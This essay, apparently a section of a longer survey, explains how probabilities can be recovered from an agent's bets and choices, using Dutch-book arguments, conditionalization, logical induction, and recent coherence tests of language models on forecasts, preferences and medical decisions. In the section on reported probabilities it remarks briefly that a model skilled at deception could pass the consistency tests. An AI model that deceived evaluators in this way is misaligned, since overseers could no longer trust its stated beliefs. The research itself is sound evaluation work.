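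The observer can find out whether the variation reflects information or error by comparing the choices with what happens. If Ann's beliefs are accurate, it rains on 80% of the days when she prefers the ticket to 60 cents, and on 40% of the others. The same check applies to the earlier example of probability matching. A subject that switched sides because it had useful cues, and used them well, would win at least the 70% it could get by always going left. Winning only 58% shows that the switching is unrelated to where the reward is.

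Private information can't explain the results of the panel experiments, because nothing a person could learn between rounds would change the chances of a device known to be fair. It is a more plausible explanation for the choices of an agent observed outside an experiment. But Lu's method needs far more data than the other tests, since it starts from the exact frequency of every choice from every menu. It also assumes that the agent's tastes stay fixed while its beliefs change. If Ann wanted money more on some rainy days than on others, her choices could vary in the same way.

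## How judgments should change with evidence and with further reasoning

If Ann looks at a barometer, her odds on rain may reasonably change. To tell whether they change by the right amount, an observer needs to know how likely she considered rain given a falling barometer. She can show this before she looks.

### Called-off bets

Suppose a bookmaker offers Ann a rain ticket that counts only if the barometer falls. If it falls, the ticket pays $1 for rain and nothing otherwise. If it rises, the bookmaker calls off the bet and returns her money, so she neither gains nor loses. Her price for the ticket therefore shows her conditional credence in rain given a fall.

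Her other prices determine what this price, *r*, should be. Suppose her credence is 0.8 that the barometer will fall and 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow. She could get the same payments from two ordinary tickets.

| | Falls, rain | Falls, no rain | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off ticket | 1 | 0 | *r* (refund) |
| $1 ticket on "falls, and rain" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket that pays *r* if the barometer rises | 0 | 0 | *r* |

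The two ordinary tickets cost her 0.4 + 0.2*r*. If the same payments have the same price, *r* = 0.4 + 0.2*r*, so *r* = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. In general,

*r* = *p*(falls, and rain) + *r* × (1 − *p*(falls)), so *r* = *p*(falls, and rain) / *p*(falls),

which is the ratio rule for conditional probability. If Ann priced the called-off ticket at $0.40 instead, the two matching tickets would cost 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.2 = $0.48. The bookmaker could sell her those two and buy the called-off ticket from her, and she would lose 8 cents whatever happened.

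An observer who has only comparisons can offer Ann a choice between two bets with the same prize, one on "falls, and rain" and the other on "falls, and no rain". Neither bet pays if the barometer rises, so Ann's choice shows whether she considers rain or no rain more likely given a fall.

None of this shows how she will bet once she has seen the barometer fall. She could price the called-off ticket at $0.50 in the morning, sell ordinary rain tickets for $0.40 in the afternoon, and be coherent both times. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) cites a 2012 study in which people's credence in one event, supposing a second had happened, did not match their credence in it after they learned that the second had happened.

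### The sure-loss argument for updating

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. An agent that learns E for certain, and nothing more, should adopt its old conditional credences given E as its new credences. Paul Teller published David Lewis's sure-loss argument for the rule in 1973.

De Bona and Staffel work through a case with the numbers above. Ann's conditional credence in rain given that the barometer falls is 0.5, but she plans to adopt a credence of 0.4 in rain if it falls. Before she looks, the bookmaker sells her two tickets. One costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains. The other costs $0.08 and pays $0.40 if the barometer rises. If the barometer falls, he then buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at her new price of $0.40.

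| | Falls, rain | Falls, no rain | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann pays for the first two tickets | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Those tickets pay her | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| She sells a rain ticket after the fall | 0.40 | 0.40 | no sale |
| She pays out on it | −1.00 | 0 | no sale |
| Ann's balance | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The loss equals her credence in a fall times the gap between her conditional credence and the one she plans to adopt, here 0.8 × 0.1. If she planned to move above 0.5, the bookmaker would reverse the trades. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from such strategies.

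The bookmaker has to know Ann's plan before she looks. Suppose she will think more about the weather after a fall and may end up at either 0.4 or 0.6. If he sells her the called-off ticket for $0.50, he can buy it back at a profit only if she ends up at 0.4, and if he buys it from her instead, he profits only if she ends up at 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that side bets on her future credence can sometimes guarantee him a profit, but only if she already has a definite credence about how she will change. Side bets wouldn't help him if she considered 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely given a fall, because their average is the 0.5 she started with.

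Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument therefore doesn't establish the rule as stated, because it counts against announcing a plan to break the rule but not against simply changing one's mind. An agent that plans to conditionalize and then fails to do so is also safe from a sure loss, since no one could have predicted the failure. In *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski says it is a major flaw to assume that the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. He still requires that no one can inflict a sure loss on the agent, but allows it to change its credences in almost any way. The argument about a single time doesn't have this gap, because the bookmaker only needs to know the agent's present prices.

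The bookmaker must also know what Ann might learn, and the possible observations must not overlap. Suppose a grape is equally likely to be under any of three cups. An experimenter who knows where it is will lift the left or middle cup, whichever is empty, and will toss a coin if both are. Ann will learn either "it isn't under the left cup" or "it isn't under the middle cup", and both are true if the grape is under the right cup. Conditionalizing on either one raises her credence in the right cup from ⅓ to ½. Ann can foresee this, and because her credence rises either way, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on the right cup from her for 33 cents now and sell it back for 50 cents later. Gallow (2019) showed that overlapping evidence can expose conditionalizers to a sure loss in this way.

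One reply is that Ann should update on the fact that she learned something, and not just on what she learned. The experimenter lifts the left cup with probability ½, which is the sum of ⅓ for cases where the grape is under the middle cup and ⅙ for cases where it is under the right. Given that the experimenter lifted the left cup, the probability that the grape is under the right one is (⅙) / (½) = ⅓, and Ann no longer faces a sure loss. But this reply works only if Ann can always tell what her evidence is, which some philosophers deny.

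Sometimes an observation makes nothing certain. If Ann glimpses the barometer in bad light, her credence that it has fallen may go from 0.8 to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule keeps her conditional credences fixed and averages them, weighted by her new credences in a fall and a rise. If her credence in rain is 0.5 given a fall and 0.1 given a rise, her overall credence in rain goes from 0.42 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Brad Armendt gave a sure-loss argument for this rule too, with the same limits, since it applies only to agents that have adopted some other rule in advance.

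Arguments of this type may also prove too much. Van Fraassen used one to defend a principle called Reflection, which requires Ann's present credence in something to be *r* on the supposition that her later credence in it will be *r*. Suppose she now has a credence of 0.4 that she could drive home safely after a party, and knows that a few drinks will raise it to 0.9. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her at $0.40 and sell it back at $0.90. She is certain to lose 50 cents, yet her present credence is the sensible one. Rescorla (2016) explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some authors conclude that sure-loss arguments over time must be faulty in general, while others try to separate the good ones from the bad. Rachael Briggs proposed a test for separating them, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that it sets the bar for coherence too high and misclassifies some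 cases of self-doubt.

The argument for conditionalization is stronger if we read it as being about Ann's state before she looks. She then values much the same bet differently in her called-off price and in her plan, and the bookmaker profits from the difference. Read this way, it is a good argument about plans, but it gives an observer no reason to expect an agent without a plan to conditionalize.

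### Updating from incoherent credences

If an agent's credences are already incoherent, a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss whatever the agent plans to do, so the sure-loss argument can't distinguish good plans from bad ones. De Bona and Staffel solve this by asking how much a plan adds to the loss.

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a credence of 0.9 that the barometer will fall, 0.1 that it will rise, 0.4 that it will fall and there will be rain, and 0.4 that it will fall and there will be no rain. The last two credences should add up to 0.9, but they add up to 0.8. If Ann and Ben divided each 0.4 by 0.9 to get their credences after a fall, they would each have about 0.44 in rain and 0.44 in no rain, which add up to only 0.89. Ann plans to have a credence of 0.5 in rain if the barometer falls, and Ben plans to have 0.3.

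They limit each stake to $1, so the loss from credences alone is, as before, the smallest sum of gaps from a coherent assignment *p*. A planned credence works like the price of a called-off ticket, so De Bona and Staffel add a similar term for each plan. The measure is the minimum over *p* of

Σ |*p*(A) − credence in A| + Σ |*p*(A and E) − planned credence in A after E × *p*(E)|,

where the first sum covers the agent's credences and the second its plans. "Plan incoherence" is the amount by which the second sum raises the minimum.

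Without counting their plans, Ann and Ben can each lose 10 cents for certain. Ann's plan adds nothing to her loss, because raising both 0.4s to 0.45 gives a nearest coherent assignment, and 0.45 / 0.9 is 0.5, which matches her plan. Ben's plan raises his loss to 23 cents. His minimum occurs when "falls, and rain" has probability 0.4 and "falls, and no rain" has probability 0.5, where his plan contributes |0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9| = 0.13.

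De Bona and Staffel call a plan that adds nothing "tolerant conditionalization". It allows any credence in rain from 4⁄9 to 5⁄9, because the missing 0.1 can be added to either of the two 0.4s or split between them. For a coherent agent that obeys the ratio rule, tolerant conditionalization is the same as ordinary conditionalization. An incoherent agent that follows it becomes coherent, whereas in the case behind Babic's objection, updating by ratios could leave an agent less coherent than before.

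The idea also applies when an agent learns nothing new about the world. If Ann "learns" only a tautology, a plan with no plan incoherence moves her to one of the nearest coherent assignments. De Bona and Staffel don't claim that she must always do this. For example, if she realises that she wrote 0.9 and 0.1 for the barometer when she meant 0.8 and 0.2, she should correct those two numbers, although by this measure the correction moves her twice as far as necessary.

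### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

Ann can find that error by adding two numbers, but other kinds of incoherence take far more work to detect. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every state, so a coherent agent's credence in the claim must be 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the credence must be 0. A credence of 0.1 is incoherent either way, though it seems right for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

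The same reasoning covers every theorem, so exact coherence requires what philosophers call logical omniscience. Conditionalization can't make an agent logically omniscient, because it starts from credences that already satisfy the ratio rule and the axioms. An agent that calculates the digit changes its credence by thinking, without observing anything new.

We could relax the requirement by demanding *p*(A) ≤ *p*(B) only after the agent has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking suggested something like this in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that it leaves open what credences to have before the proof. Another suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richard Pettigrew, is to count a sure loss against an agent only if it loses in every world that is possible as far as it knows. A credence of 0.1 in the digit is then no fault. But an observer applying this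 standard has to find out which logical connections the agent sees.

### Choices that reveal a missed implication

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) shows how choices can reveal which implications an agent perceives. Its agents bet on sentences instead of sets of states. A bet can list several sentences, and it pays its prize once if at least one of them is true. Suppose Ann holds a bet on "it rains", and someone offers to add "it rains and the barometer falls" to the list. If she sees that the new sentence implies the old one, the addition is worth nothing to her. In general, an agent perceives that A implies B if it is indifferent between a bet on B and a bet on the list "A, B".

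Their main example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). Subjects read about Linda, who is outspoken and was concerned with social justice as a student, and 85% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first implies the second. Suppose one subject values a $1 bet on "feminist" at ½, on "teller and feminist" at ¼ and on "teller" at ⅛. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give two explanations of these values. The subject may silently add "only" to the shorter sentences, so that "teller" means "teller but not feminist" and "feminist" means "feminist but not teller". Or the subject may see that "teller and feminist" implies "feminist" but miss that it implies "teller".

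| The bet pays if at least one of these is true | Value if the subject adds "only" | Value if the subject misses one implication |
|---|---|---|
| feminist | ½ | ½ |
| teller and feminist | ¼ | ¼ |
| teller | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| feminist; teller and feminist | ¾ | ½ |
| teller; teller and feminist | ⅜ | ⅜ |

The bets on single sentences have the same values in both columns, so only the bet on "feminist; teller and feminist" separates the two explanations. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, from bets on single sentences, an observer can never rule out that the agent sees every implication but judges likelihoods in ways that break the rules of probability. Many experiments use only such bets, so they can't separate errors of logic from errors of probability.

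A missed implication may also reflect missing information. Someone who doesn't infer "the water is boiling" from "the temperature is above 150 degrees" may have a different air pressure or temperature scale in mind. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin extend their method to separate such misunderstandings from faulty inference. They also find that learning can make an agent stop recognizing an implication. For example, a subject might understand an experiment's instructions at the start but no longer understand them after watching the experiment go exactly as described.

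### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for reasoners that can't see every implication but can keep thinking. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow "deductive process" proves one theorem after another, and the reasoner can use its results.

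A trader is a strategy that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices. The theory covers only efficient traders, meaning that a computer can work out their trades for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. This excludes a trader that makes money only by doing a huge calculation the reasoner had no time for.

Traders also need a way to value shares in sentences that have been neither proved nor disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction values a trader's holdings in every "propositionally consistent world", which is an assignment of true and false that is consistent with the meanings of words like "and" and "not" and with everything proved so far. One share in a sentence and one in its negation are together worth $1 in every such world. If shares paid out only on a proof, prices would instead measure provability, and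 a sentence and its negation might both be worth nothing because neither has a proof.

A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay below some fixed limit over all days and all these worlds, while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This condition is weaker than the ban on sure losses, because it allows traders to make some money. It also doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the reasoner will update, since traders can respond to prices as they change.

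Suppose the price of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at 30 cents and sell it at 60, over and over, never risking more than the first 30 cents. Its gains would have no limit, which the criterion rules out, so a logical inductor's prices must converge.

Suppose the claim that a computer program outputs 0 on a certain input stays priced at 60 cents, and the claim that it outputs 1 stays at 50 cents, even after the deductive process has proved that they can't both be true. A trader can then sell a share in each every day and gain at least 10 cents a day without risk, as the bookmaker did with Ann's rain and no-rain tickets. The settled prices must therefore add up to no more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues use arguments like this to prove that a logical inductor's prices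 are coherent in the limit. The price of a theorem approaches $1, the price of a contradiction approaches $0, and if A implies B, the limiting price of A is no higher than that of B.

Coherence in the limit would be a weak standard by itself. A reasoner could price both claims about the program at $1 and correct the prices only after running the program. If it did this for input after input, an efficient trader could learn the pattern and exploit it, so the criterion rules out doing this indefinitely. A logical inductor learns such patterns long before it can check the individual cases. It also learns to give "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large *n*, if the digits are hard to predict.

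Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it simulates more traders and chooses prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

### What holds only in the limit

In this theory, "approximately coherent" describes an endless sequence of prices, not the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its prices were changed on a finite number of days. It could therefore price every sentence and its negation at 99 cents each for the first million days. An observer who has seen only those days can't tell whether the reasoner is a logical inductor. An incoherence measure would detect the fault on the first day, but would not show whether the reasoner would later correct it.

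Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees give poor bounds on how fast prices converge, that their algorithm wastes resources, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. They call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs.

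Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to choices. In each round, their agent picks one of the available options, estimates the reward it will get and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements:

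- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure reward *x*, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly *x*. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, more than promised, so the estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The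 same argument works for any promise between 0.49 and 0.5.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of *x* and 0.5, and its rewards must match those estimates on average. To achieve this, the agent must take the bet when *x* is below 0.5 and the sure reward when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. An observer who used the matching method on this agent would eventually find a probability of one half for each digit, although full coherence would require 0 or 1.

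Oesterheld and colleagues' theory also covers cases where omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option pays ½, and another pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would pick the first option would know that the second was worth 1 and pick that instead, but if it knew it would pick the second, it would know that the second was worth 0 and pick the first. Their agent learns to take the first option and to expect ½, because a hypothesis that recommends that option and predicts a payoff of ½ is always correct.

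These agents avoid sure losses only in the limit. If some option guarantees at least a certain reward in every round, they learn to get at least that much on average, but this can take arbitrarily long. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of this kind can't determine the odds at which someone should bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, and that a rational agent needn't bet 50–50 on remote digits of π "out-of-the-box".

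## What tests on AI systems have found

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by giving a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. Researchers can put thousands of questions to such a model, with no trace of earlier answers each time, and give it choices too complex for a chimpanzee to follow. They can also ask it for its probabilities. But a model that reports a 70% chance of rain may not act on that figure, so researchers can't establish how models choose from their stated probabilities alone.

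### Stated probabilities

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that several families of language models stated systematically incoherent probabilities. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency checks for language model forecasters*, asked for forecasts of logically linked events, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. According to Andrews, they measured incoherence by how much an adversary could improve the forecasts whatever happened. The same idea applied to Ann, who could have cut 0.005 from her squared error by moving from 0.60 and 0.50 to the nearest coherent pair.

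Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations even in models that reason at length before answering. They also found that consistency predicted accuracy, so consistency checks can help estimate a model's accuracy before the outcomes are known. Training for accuracy also seems to improve consistency. When Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, its violations on the same checks fell, although the training did not reward consistency.

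Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied whether a model's probabilities drift as it answers the same question repeatedly. They prompted two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to write a long list of answers to a multiple-choice question. Before each answer, they read the probability of every option directly from the model's calculations. They tested whether the model's current probability for an option equals the average of its later probabilities for that option, weighted by how likely the model is to give each possible series of answers in between. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

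Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.6. If it writes A, the probability rises to 0.7, and if it writes something else, the probability falls to 0.45. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, so the condition holds. If the later values were 0.7 and 0.6 instead, the average would be 0.66. You could then predict that the probability would rise on average, much as Ann could predict that her credence in the right-hand cup would rise whichever empty cup the experimenter lifted.

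Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A steady average doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because rises after some answers may offset falls after others. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by adding to the prompt a few "seed" answers collected by asking the question in the ordinary way. They reduced it further by training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones.

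The probabilities a model settles on aren't always good. On a set of commonsense questions, the top answer in Llama's unseeded lists was right only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked directly. With five seed answers, the lists also reached 78%, but the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.127 to 0.197. After the extra training, the gap with five seeds was 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that the condition is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning but doesn't ensure that confidence matches accuracy.

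It is also unclear whether the model's confidence in each answer drifted. These numbers are the model's probabilities of writing each letter, and the prompt instructed it to write letters at random in proportion to its confidence, ignoring its earlier answers. A model that is bad at producing random letters could fail the test without any change in how plausible it finds each answer.

### Choices between outcomes

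The earliest results on choice looked better. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. But there were fairly few budgets, and even a perfect score doesn't show that a single probability can explain the choices. Ann's two purchases scored 1, although no single probability of rain could explain them.

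Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between outcomes from a list of 510, ranging from personal finances to world politics. They reported that the choices were largely transitive, that a utility function could represent them, and that larger models were more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They wanted to know whether the preferences carry over to new cases.

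A model that chooses a good electric generator over some other outcome B should also choose an excellent generator over B. If it chooses B instead, and also prefers the excellent generator to the good one, its preferences are circular. Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They had each model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed outcomes 20 times, reversing the order of the two options half the time. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve showing how often the model chose each version, so there are 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

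| Model | Picks the better version when comparing two directly | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, without reasoning | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without reasoning | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
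| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Average over all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The first column of figures shows that the models' direct comparisons match the intended order of the ladders, so a falling curve usually conflicts with the model's own comparisons and not just with the researchers' opinion of what is better.

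Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence grows with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Letting a model reason before answering raised the share of curves that never fall by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models. Reasoning made little difference to some other models, and in GLM-4.5 Hybrid the share dropped from 79.5% to 70.7%.

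It is less clear how much incoherence these figures imply, because a curve has six steps and a single small dip fails it. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average pass rate. The test is also easier for a model whose choices rarely change along a ladder, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 has the most curves that never fall but the fewest with a clear trend, and its average curves are noticeably flat. A flat curve may be perfectly coherent, since the other outcome may be better than all seven versions, but a model with flat curves faces fewer close decisions that it could get wrong. Ajayi and colleagues also admit that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

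The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because an agent with a stable utility function and an occasional slip could fit most of the choices in Mazeika and colleagues' study and still fail a third or more of the curves. The curves are evidence against the stronger claim that a fitted utility function will reliably predict a model's choices in slightly altered cases. They are not evidence about plausibility judgments, because the model compares descriptions of the world without having to judge whether they are true.

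In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility for gambles with known chances. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered at once.

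Tak and colleagues then examined Qwen3, a small reasoning model. When offered a sure sum or a gamble with a stated chance of winning, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sure sum. Its utility was nearly proportional to the amount of money, and it hardly distorted the stated chances. An observer could therefore treat dollars as utility, apply Ramsey's ratio to Qwen3's choices, and recover the chances in the prompt fairly accurately.

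This worked only when the prompt was neutral. When the researchers told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. The probability of winning inferred from the same ratio would then be close to zero for every gamble, although the stated chances hadn't changed.

Qwen3 also strongly preferred a known 50% chance to a bet on an unknown mixture. As with boxes K and U, this conflicts with probability theory only if the model prefers the known chance whichever colour wins. Tak and colleagues expected a model with no aversion to unknown chances to be indifferent between the two bets, since they wrote the prompt to give no information about the mixture.

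### Whether reported probabilities explain decisions

An observer who can ask an agent for probabilities and watch its choices can test whether the two fit together. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They also knew whether the patient had the condition.

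They didn't assume that they knew the model's utilities or that it always picked the best action. Their agent may choose partly at random, as long as it balances expected utility against some penalty that depends only on how likely it is to take each action. For example, it may pick better actions more often but sometimes pick worse ones. Utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the description. Without this limit, any behaviour would fit, as it did when utility could depend on the whole history.

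Even with so few assumptions, the reported probability must meet two conditions if it is the belief behind the model's decisions. One is that, among patients for whom the model reports the same probability, its decisions must give no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill.

| Decision | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
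| Diagnoses the condition | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Rules it out | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The model's decisions separate the ill patients from the healthy ones quite well, although it reports the same 30% probability of illness for all of them. If 30% were its belief about each patient, a patient's description could influence the decision only through that number, and any other differences between decisions would be due to chance. About 30% of the patients should then be ill in both of the groups formed by its decisions. So the model is using information that its reports leave out.

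A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would meet this condition, so Yamin and colleagues need another. As the reported probability rises, decisions must shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Let *d*ₐ be the utility of action *a* if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model takes the action when it reports *p*. Then

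Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ, summed over the actions,

must not fall as *p* rises. For example, let *d* be 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If the model takes these actions in 10%, 30% and 60% of cases when it reports 20%, the sum is 0.25. If it takes them in 50%, 30% and 20% of cases when it reports 60%, the sum is 0.65, as it should be. Since the observer doesn't know the *d*'s, a linear program searches for values that make the sum rise throughout.

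Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that can be tested with such data. If the reports meet both, some near-rational agent that held the reported probabilities would behave just as the model does. This doesn't prove that the model holds those probabilities, and a model that was good enough at deception could meet both conditions.

The researchers ran the tests on four model configurations and four tasks, which covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of configuration and task, the decisions carried information about the patient's condition that the reported probabilities left out. To measure how much information, the researchers predicted the condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together, and compared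 the squared errors.

| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the decision | Tasks where decisions clearly moved with the reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Of the seven combinations without a clear upward movement, only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly moved the wrong way. The other six were consistent with decisions that never moved against the reported probabilities. For the stronger models, the reported probability therefore seems to be a decent but incomplete summary of what guides their decisions.

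A model can report its beliefs honestly but incompletely. If it rounds 27% and 33% to 30% but acts on the finer figures, its decisions will carry more information about its beliefs than its reports do. The same is true if its reports vary slightly at random from one conversation to the next. The failures show that the reported number isn't the exact belief behind the decisions, but it could still be a rounded or noisy version of that belief.

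Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's reported probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives a patient a 60% chance of being under 50 and a 40% chance of being older, and puts the probability of disease at 0.2 for the younger group and 0.5 for the older, its overall probability of disease should be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. The models typically departed from this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on real data, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the tests involving decisions did not always do well on this one. So a model's reports can explain its decisions fairly well and still be incoherent.

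### Probabilities recovered from an agent's pursuit of goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover probabilities from choices alone, without requiring the agent's preferences to meet any of Savage's conditions. They assume instead that the agent is good at achieving goals set by the observer, so the observer doesn't have to work out what the agent wants. The probabilities they recover are transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A full set of these is a "world model", because it can be used to simulate what would happen under any plan.

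One method is to give the agent a goal of the form "achieve this or that", where it can't achieve both. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve. This is like Savage's comparison, with success as the prize for either alternative.

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 30% of the time and then swings shut. The observer asks it to push ten times and aim for either at most *k* openings or more than *k*. To make its choice visible, the robot must ring a bell before the first push if it chooses "at most *k*". With *k* = 2, the chance of at most 2 openings is about 0.38, so a robot that maximizes its chance of success stays silent. With *k* = 3, the chance of at most 3 is about 0.65, so it rings. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the range would narrow to between about 0.296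 and 0.306.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If this holds for all goals with up to *n* steps in sequence, the observer's estimate of a transition probability *P* is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.07. It falls to about 0.02 if the agent can handle goals with 1,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can achieve its share of very long goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the possible error with 1,001 steps is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be this competent without having learned about the event at all.

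An agent that cares only about the next state can choose perfectly if it knows which action is more likely to lead to the state it wants, even if it doesn't know how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract informative limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices. In their experiments, the estimated probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals. They could also recover accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the theorem assumes.

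The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims the same conclusion under broader conditions.

The result shows that the information is present in how the agent acts, but not that the agent stores or consults anything like a table of probabilities. It also reveals little about mistaken beliefs. The recovered numbers are close to the true chances because the agent is competent. An agent with badly wrong beliefs would fail at some of the goals, so the theorem would not apply to it. Savage's approach can identify even wildly inaccurate probabilities, but it requires the agent's preferences to be orderly.

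### Coherence as a test without an answer key

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train language models. Most tests compare a model's responses with correct answers or human judgments. A coherence test needs only the model's own responses, so a computer can generate choice problems, give them to the model and score the results. The score is the guaranteed loss for stated probabilities, Afriat's index for budget choices, and the index E for bets on states. Developers could report these scores or train the model to improve them.

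Researchers have already tested many separate requirements, such as transitivity. Andrews argues that each theorem gives a complete list of requirements, and that nobody has to decide in advance which probabilities or utilities the model should have.

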